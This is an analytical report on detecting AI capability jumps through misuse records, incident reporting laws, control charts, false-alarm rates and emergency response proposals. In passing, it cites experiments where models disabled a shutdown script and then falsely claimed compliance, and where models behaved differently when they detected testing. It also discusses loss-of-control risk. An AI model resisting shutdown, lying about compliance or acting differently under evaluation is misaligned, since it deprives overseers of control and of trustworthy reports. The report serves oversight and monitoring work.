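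The most useful records for detecting a capability jump would probably show how people's use changes after a release, for example whether they hand over longer tasks and correct the results less often. Published usage indexes, such as Anthropic's data on the tasks people give Claude, show outsiders some of this, but mostly as shares of total use. If programming makes up 40 of 100 conversations and later 60 of 200, its share falls from 40% to 30% even though its volume has grown by half.

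Misuse records cover refused requests, banned accounts and investigations of particular groups. Mengesha and colleagues cite Verizon's 2026 data-breach report, which includes an analysis of 793 malicious users whom Anthropic identified between March 2025 and February 2026. The median user sought help with about 15 attack techniques, and a few sought help with 40 or 50. Verizon concluded that AI mainly automates well-known techniques and helps attackers use them at scale. The number of techniques per attacker is a better indicator of capability than the number of banned accounts, although attackers who try more techniques are probably also easier to catch.

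Single cases can be more informative than totals, as they were for new diseases. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its programming tool, Claude Code, in a large cyberattack with little human involvement. A monthly count of banned accounts would not have revealed this new kind of attack.

Ban totals are hard to interpret because the company's detection changes. Suppose 2,000 accounts break the rules each month and the company catches half of them. If a better filter catches 80%, bans rise from 1,000 to 1,600 without more misuse. The company could correct for this by planting test accounts and measuring how many it catches, or by running an unchanged filter alongside the new one. Refusal counts have a similar problem, since a stricter model refuses more of the same requests.

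Developers also see only how their own systems are used. People can download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where no company logs the requests. Criminals who switch to these models disappear from developers' records, so measured misuse can fall while actual misuse grows. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a developer's records are most informative soon after a jump, before open-weight models catch up.

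Companies also decide what to publish and when. A threat report describes the cases a company found and chose to disclose, so a quarter with no reported cases may only mean that no report came out. Companies' definitions differ too. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts with Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations. Anthropic found a severe potential for "disempowerment" in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, and that share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two measures overlap but aren't comparable, and the rise alone doesn't show whether the models or their users changed.

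### What reporting laws would add

Laws could make some of these records regular and comparable, but current laws will supply few data points. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither law requires public disclosure of incident reports. SB 53's thresholds for catastrophic harm include death or serious injury to more than 50 people and more than $1 billion in property damage. Gomez and colleagues point out that even the theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only trigger they found that doesn't require confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls.

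If such a law produced two reports a year on average, chance alone would produce four or more in one year out of seven, so a doubling of the true rate would be almost impossible to detect for years. The reports would still be valuable as individual cases if the authorities shared them.

The EU AI Act covers more systems, and its duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. But all four of its categories of serious incident generally require harm to have occurred, and reports go to different authorities that have no duty to combine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also counts China among the places with mandatory reporting because providers there must report illegal content to the government, though those reports may reflect censorship more than AI capability.

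Both SB 53 and the EU Act treat incidents one at a time, which hides harms that are individually small but very common. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok generated about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour at the peak of one episode. No single image would come close to meeting SB 53's thresholds. EU rules for banks, by contrast, require firms to count together computer failures that have the same cause.

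Other industries show that much more complete reporting is possible. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that US aviation systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. California's rules for self-driving cars come closest to providing the data needed for statistical monitoring, with a low threshold for reporting, a fixed deadline and a record of miles driven. Cruise's suspension is clearly visible in the data collected under these rules.

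For harms that never stop entirely, Gomez and colleagues propose raising an alarm when the rate, severity or distribution changes abnormally, as banks do with fraud losses. A control chart can detect abnormal changes in a rate. To use one, companies would first have to agree on categories and then report rates at fixed intervals, which neither SB 53 nor the EU Act currently requires.

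## False alarms, rare events and the combination of signals

Vulnerability counts, unemployment claims, share prices and incident reports have serious weaknesses, so an agency looking for capability jumps would probably monitor many series at once. Monitoring more series catches more kinds of jump but produces more false alarms. With 100 monthly series and ordinary settings, only about a quarter of the alarms would correspond to a real jump, even if every series behaved exactly as the theory assumes. Whether that proportion is acceptable depends on what the agency does after an alarm.

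### How many alarms are real

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a jump *J* after an alarm *A*:

P(J | A) = P(A | J) · P(J) / [P(A | J) · P(J) + P(A | no J) · P(no J)]

The numerator is how often a jump and an alarm occur together, and the denominator is how often alarms occur for any reason. For a system that runs all the time, it is easier to count both per year. If jumps occur *λ* times a year, the system detects a share *s* of them, and it raises *F* false alarms a year, then

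positive predictive value = s·λ / (s·λ + F)

Suppose the agency runs a one-sided CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5 on each of 100 independent series. Each chart raises a false alarm every 931 months on average, so together they raise about 1.3 false alarms a year (100 × 12 / 931). If a real jump occurs every two years and the charts detect 80% of jumps, there are 0.4 correct alarms a year. The positive predictive value is 0.4 / 1.7, or 24%.

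Raising *h* to about 6.15 cuts false alarms to 0.4 a year, so half of all alarms are real. But a shift of one standard deviation then takes about 13 months to detect instead of 10. The table repeats the calculation for other base rates. Past capability tests suggest between 0.2 and 0.9 jumps a year, depending on the definition.

| Real jumps | Share of alarms that are real at h = 5 | h at which half are real | Delay at that h |
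|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 6% | 7.8 | 16 months |
| One in five years | 11% | 7.1 | 14 months |
| One in two years | 24% | 6.15 | 13 months |
| 0.9 a year | 36% | 5.6 | 11 months |
| Two a year | 55% | 4.8 | 10 months |

The table makes the high thresholds look better than they are, because it is based on the assumption that they still catch 80% of jumps. It also counts several alarms from one jump as a single alarm.

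The agency could not quickly learn the actual positive predictive value of its alarms from experience. At 1.7 alarms a year, collecting ten would take about six years, and ten are too few to reliably distinguish a positive predictive value of 24% from one of 40%.

### Axelsson's needle in a haystack

The classic statement of this problem comes from computer security. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagines a small office network that logs a million records a day. Two intrusions a day affect ten records each, so one record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it catches 70% of intrusions with the same false alarm rate, 42% of its alarms are false. If it catches every intrusion but wrongly flags one harmless record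 in 1,000, about 98% are false.

Axelsson concludes that the ability to suppress false alarms limits such a system much more than the ability to recognize attacks does. The same is true of the 100 charts. Catching every jump instead of 80% would raise the share of alarms that are real only from 24% to 28%, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 38%.

Several of the detectors Axelsson reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high for this imagined office. Detectors that looked for known patterns of attack came closer to the required rate, but their detection rates fell sharply on previously unseen attacks. Axelsson cautions that the base rate was a guess, and that as much work remained to prove detectors could never be good enough as to prove they could.

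Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that false-alarm rates had fallen at most about tenfold in two decades, while the volume of data had grown by much more. At a false-positive rate of 0.37%, a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day would need about 37,000 analysts on each shift to check every alarm. The figure is this extreme because it treats every packet as a separate case, and Erbacher concedes that the problem is smaller for whole sessions.

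Some practitioners reply that false alarms matter less than missed attacks. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) reported far more false positives than expected but still favored having human analysts sift through them. Others add that an analyst can dismiss most false alarms at a glance, but Erbacher points out that nobody has tested this. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a compromise in which policies include a waiting time, because acting on every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

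An agency watching for capability jumps has a far more favorable base rate than Axelsson's office, one month in 24 rather than one record in 50,000, and two alarms a year would not overwhelm anyone. But a security officer can usually open the logs and find out what happened, whereas the agency may never learn for certain what caused a rise in fraud reports or unemployment claims.

### Wrong baselines and shared errors

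The figure of 24% assumes that the agency knows every baseline exactly. Suppose that half of the 100 baselines are too low and half too high, each by a quarter of a standard deviation, the typical error with 16 months of past data. Each chart with a low baseline then raises a false alarm every 142 months, so the 50 together raise 4.2 a year. The other 50 charts raise almost none. With these errors, only 9% of alarms are real.

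Series can also share errors. If 30 of them come from one catalogue, a change in its rules can set off 30 alarms in the same month. These alarms appear to confirm one another, although they have a single trivial cause. The vulnerability alarm of March 2026, for example, came largely from expanded cataloguing. If one such disruption occurs each year and the agency counts it as one false alarm, the share of alarms that are real falls from 24% to 15%.

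A chart can raise an alarm because the series shifted for a reason unrelated to AI capability. No published run length accounts for such alarms, because the chart has correctly detected a shift.

### Correcting for many tests over time

If an agency tested 100 series every month at a 1% threshold, it would get about one false alarm a month. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.01% here, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a given month at or below 1%. Controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false, is less strict. Both corrections apply to a single round of tests, so the chance of at least one false alarm still grows as the agency repeats the tests each month.

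Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, show that repeated monitoring conflicts with the usual definition of a false discovery rate. Even if nothing ever changes, any detector with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm. If the agency reports at that moment, 100% of its reported changes are false, no matter how long the average wait for an alarm is.

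Their solution is to let the permitted error grow with the time spent waiting. They require that

false discovery rate at the time of the report ≤ α × expected months of monitoring

whatever rule the agency uses to decide when to report. An agency that expects to monitor for 60 months and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% sets *α* to 0.1/60. If no series ever changes, this also guarantees at least 600 months on average before the first false alarm from the whole set. The 100 charts with *h* = 5 would raise one after about nine months.

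The method gives each series an e-detector, the betting-based statistic that needs few assumptions about the data. The simplest version reports a change in a series when its e-detector reaches 100/*α*, or 60,000. A less strict version reports *i* series together if each has reached 60,000/*i*, so ten series rising together need only 6,000 each. For a shift of one standard deviation, a single series would take roughly 20 months to reach its threshold, and ten series together would reach theirs four to five months sooner. This is slow, but the guarantee holds even when the series are correlated, provided each e-detector remains valid when the data from all the other series are also known.

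*Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a Bayesian alternative. The agency calculates the probability that each series has changed and reports a series once that probability passes, say, 90%. On average, at most 10% of its reports will be false. This method is usually faster, but it works only if the assumed base rate and distributions are about right.

All these corrections limit false reports of a shift in the data. The expansion of the vulnerability catalogue would have counted as a correct discovery because it did shift the data. An agency could therefore keep its false discovery rate at 10% even if most of its alarms had nothing to do with AI.

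### Adding up weak evidence

Tracking more series means correcting for more tests, but it also adds evidence, because a broad jump should affect several series. Suppose a jump raises each of 25 independent series by a fifth of a standard deviation. A standard CUSUM with *h* = 5 on any one of them would take nearly 200 months to detect the jump. Averaging the 25 series reduces the random scatter to a fifth, so the jump equals one standard deviation of the average, and the same chart detects it in about 10 months.

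This advantage shrinks quickly if the series are correlated. For *N* series with the same correlation *ρ* between every pair, the variance of the average is

[1 + (N − 1) · ρ] / N

With *N* = 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the rise is 0.54 standard deviations instead of one, and detection takes about 32 months.

A plain average also assumes that the change begins in every series at once. Summing the CUSUMs avoids this assumption. Each series keeps its own chart, and the agency raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. When nothing has changed, a CUSUM with *k* = 0.5 has an average value of about 0.5, so ten total about 5, with a standard deviation of about 3. If all ten climb to 2, the total is 20, far outside its usual range, although no single chart is close to 5. Halme and Koivunen note that the method still works when the series change at different times. This suits AI data,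 since a model might affect software flaws within weeks and hiring only after months.

Summing across 100 series is a poor choice if the jump affects only one, because noise from the other 99 hides it. Halme and Koivunen simulated changes in 1, 25, 50 and all 100 series, keeping the total strength of the evidence the same. Methods that discard weak evidence from individual series were fastest when one series changed, but lost their advantage as more changed. A method that pools information from all the series improved as more of them changed. Nobody knows how many series the next jump will affect, so running one detector of each kind is a sensible compromise. Halme and Koivunen suggest something similar.

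Multivariate charts take the correlations into account directly. The oldest, Harold Hotelling's *T²* chart, measures how unusual a whole set of values is. For two standardized series with correlation *ρ*, the statistic is

T² = (z₁² − 2ρ·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose unemployment claims from AI-exposed jobs and from other jobs have a correlation of 0.8. If both are two standard deviations above normal, a weak economy is a likely explanation, and *T²* is 4.4, a level it reaches by chance about one month in nine. A recession would not produce claims that high from exposed jobs while the others stayed normal. In that case *T²* is 11.1, a level it reaches by chance about one month in 260.

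*T²* has practical drawbacks. It reacts to falls as well as rises. Like a Shewhart chart, it uses only the latest month, though an exponentially weighted version can detect smaller, lasting shifts. It also requires an estimate of the correlation between every pair of series. With 100 series there are 4,950 correlations, and five years of monthly data are too few to calculate *T²* unless the analyst assumes a simpler correlation structure. Halme and Koivunen warn that theoretically optimal methods can perform much worse when their assumptions are slightly wrong.

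### Three signals that may be one

Bayesian updating combines evidence of different kinds, including evidence that does not come from a chart. It is simplest in odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

With one jump every two years, the odds of a jump in a particular month are 1 to 23. A signal that appears in 50% of months with a jump and 10% of months without one has a likelihood ratio of 5. Three independent signals of this strength multiply the odds by 125, giving odds of 125 to 23, or a probability of 84%.

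If the three signals all carry the same information, they multiply the odds by 5 only once, which gives odds of 5 to 23 and a probability of 18%. Real signals usually overlap only partly. If the first signal multiplies the odds by 5, the second by a further 2 and the third by a further 1.5, the probability is 39%.

Signals in AI data can repeat one another in many ways. A widely publicized model release can lead companies to search for more software flaws, investors to sell software shares and victims to suspect AI in a fraud, all in the same month. These records look independent because they come from different institutions, but each could be a response to the same headlines. Before multiplying, an analyst should ask whether one event other than a jump could have caused all the signals.

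The absence of a signal is also evidence. A signal that appears in half of the months with a jump and a tenth of the others is absent in 50% of the months with a jump and 90% of the others, so its absence multiplies the odds of a jump by 0.56. If three such signals appear and three others are absent, the probability of a jump is 48%, compared with 84% when the absent signals are ignored. An agency that lists only the signals that appeared will regularly overstate the probability of a jump.

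### A cheap test before an expensive restriction

How probable a jump has to be before somebody acts depends on what the action costs. If acting now costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L* in the event of a real jump, it is worthwhile when

p · L > C,     or     p > C / L

An agency can apply this rule to each possible response separately. The amounts here are invented:

| Response | Cost | Loss prevented if the jump is real | Minimum probability |
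|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the data's publisher whether anything changed | $5,000 | $5 million | 0.1% |
| Run a targeted test of available models | $200,000 | $50 million | 0.4% |
| Warn the organizations most at risk | $20 million | $100 million | 20% |
| Restrict deployment | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% |

A 24% probability of a real jump justifies the phone call, the test and perhaps a warning, but not the restriction. Suppose the test detects 90% of real jumps and gives a false positive in 5% of cases where there was no jump. A positive result multiplies the odds by 18 and raises the probability from 24% to 85%, which justifies the restriction. A negative result lowers the probability from 24% to 3%.

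If the first response to an alarm is inexpensive, the agency can use a more sensitive setting. With *h* = 3, the 100 charts raise about ten false alarms a year instead of 1.3, but they detect a shift of one standard deviation four months sooner. The extra tests cost about $1.8 million a year. With 0.4 detected jumps a year, the benefit exceeds this cost if each month of earlier detection is worth more than about $1.1 million. But only 4% of the alarms are real, so one positive test raises the probability of a real jump to just 41%. The agency would need a second, independent test before restricting anything.

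Testing after every alarm at *h* = 3 costs about $2.1 million a year, while testing the available models every month costs $2.4 million. One objection to the whole approach is that if tests are this cheap, an agency should run them on a schedule. The alarms would then be useful mainly for deciding which ability to test, since nobody can test for everything each month.

Each extra month of delay can also do more harm than the last, for example when criminals copy a technique from one another. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of the CUSUM for losses that grow by a factor *β* each period. It adds ln *β* to the sum each period. If losses grow by 10% a month, this adds 0.095 a month and reduces the usual allowance from 0.5 to about 0.4. The chart therefore climbs faster, and the agency has to raise the threshold somewhat to keep false alarms equally rare.

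Some people who worry about catastrophic outcomes would take much stronger action even at a low probability. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) argues that loss of control, in which people can no longer restrain an AI system, should be a security priority even if the worst case has only a 5% chance of happening. The formula partly supports this. At 5%, a restriction that costs $1 billion is worthwhile if it would prevent more than $20 billion in harm. But *L* includes only the harm that the restriction would prevent, which may be a small part of the total if anyone can already download the model.

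A negative test is also weaker evidence than the calculation suggests if models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which models did so. The agency can test only the models it has access to, so testing could miss a jump in a foreign or secretly used model.

### What the proposals for governments specify

Proposals for detecting AI emergencies tend to be clearer about who should receive a warning than about how strong the evidence must be. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

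Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, recommend regular government interviews with developers' employees, a hotline with trained staff, and auditors who work inside the companies. These channels rely on people who have seen a model's behavior directly, which avoids many of the problems with indirect signals. A new emergency unit would forecast dangerous capabilities and alert national security advisers. They also suggest agreeing in advance on triggers for emergency plans and practicing the plans in drills.

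Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), an opinion piece by the head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a weekly council of AI companies and security officials. The council would write a classified assessment of the most plausible scenarios, with the evidence for and against each. One senior White House official would receive it and could order more government testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. This is close to a staged response, with testing as the least drastic step. The proposal's weak point is that the council is supposed to look for the most dangerous plausible explanation of the signals. A group that does this every week will find an alarming explanation every week, so the council's usefulness depends heavily on how seriously it takes the evidence against that explanation.

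Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5. Signs of trouble that appear only in research put the world at level 1, and isolated incidents in real use raise it to level 2. Level 3 requires consistent patterns across several deployments, or two indicators in the same system. Level 4 covers widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, or measurable harm. Counting indicators is a simple way to combine evidence, but it treats them as more independent than they are. In one experiment the paper cites, models disabled a script meant to shut them down, and some then claimed to have complied. That one episode shows both self-preservation and deception, two of the seven indicators.

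The most detailed decision procedure comes from Gomez and colleagues, who use eight criteria to sort incidents into "escalate", "alert" and "discard". The first criterion requires showing that AI was a cause. The procedure then immediately escalates any incident that involves theft of a model's weights, a developer's loss of control, or help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, even without confirmed harm, much as a single case of smallpox triggers an international health notification. Smaller incidents with a shared cause count together. On ten documented incidents, the procedure escalated five, issued alerts for two and discarded three. Because the test used known incidents, it mainly shows what the procedure would miss, and measuring false alarms would require a sample of ordinary reports. A rise in fraud or unemployment claims alone would probably fail the first criterion, since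 nobody could yet show that AI had caused it.

Official steps are also most developed for incidents that somebody has already observed. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) lists ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. They include monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, preserving evidence, shutting down the activity, verifying containment before a restart, and notifying the government. The proposed Kill Switch Act would go further by letting the secretary of Homeland Security order corrective action after determining that a covered incident had occurred, with fines of up to $20 million a day for ignoring an emergency order (Faegre Drinker, 2026). Requiring a formal finding before such an expensive step is consistent with the cost rule.

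Other proposals concern where warnings would go. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, calls for an AI threat fusion center, and *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) would build on China's emergency management system. The Associated Press's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China* (2026) reports that the US has proposed a mechanism for it and China to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security.

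These systems would need a level for statistical alarms that nobody has yet confirmed as incidents. The lowest level of the US scale for cyber incidents covers unconfirmed or insignificant incidents, according to Matthews in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. An agency could register an alarm at that level, check the data and run a test, and raise the level only if the test were positive.

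### Evasion, silence and fatigue

The people behind a wave of misuse, unlike a virus, can study the alarm system. Axelsson notes that an attacker can gradually teach an anomaly detector to treat illegal activity as normal. This works on any baseline that the analyst keeps updating. Attackers can also keep their effect small enough to delay detection. A CUSUM with *h* = 5 would take five years on average to detect a fraud group that raises one series by 0.4 standard deviations, which is less than the allowance of 0.5.

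Spreading the fraud over 25 types at that level yields 25 times as much as limiting it to one, without raising an alarm on any single chart. The agency could catch this by also charting the average. If the series were independent, the average would rise by two standard deviations and raise an alarm in about four months. Combining series therefore helps detect evasion as well as weak signals.

Keeping the threshold secret would also help, but then nobody outside the agency could judge how well it had worked. The Sahm rule for recessions was public, so everyone could see that it failed in 2024. One compromise is to deposit the threshold with an independent auditor and publish it after a few years.

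Organizations that supply the data may have reasons to stop if reports lead to restrictions, fines or bad publicity. They can also define incidents more narrowly or look for them less carefully. Suppose a jump raises the true number of incidents from 200 a month to 260, while the share that companies report falls from 50% to 38%. The reported count would fall from 100 to about 99, hiding the jump. The Kill Switch Act could create such an incentive because the bill would require companies to file a report within 15 days of using one of the emergency capabilities it covers.

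Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who disclose problems. Gomez and colleagues note that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, which gives people less reason to hide them. An agency can also treat a missing or unusually low report as a signal.

The officials who receive the alarms also adapt. Axelsson cites research on power stations, paper mills and ships which suggests that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. Burglars have long exploited this loss of trust by attacking during normal working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. With a positive predictive value of 24%, there is a 44% chance that the first three alarms are all false, and a 26% chance that the first five are. An official could easily spend three years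 in the job without seeing a correct alarm.

A routine first response reduces this problem, because the agency can order a $200,000 test without first believing the alarm. Drills keep the later steps in working order. The agency should also record the outcome of each alarm and state in advance how many false alarms it expects, so that a new official can tell a chance run of them from a broken detector.
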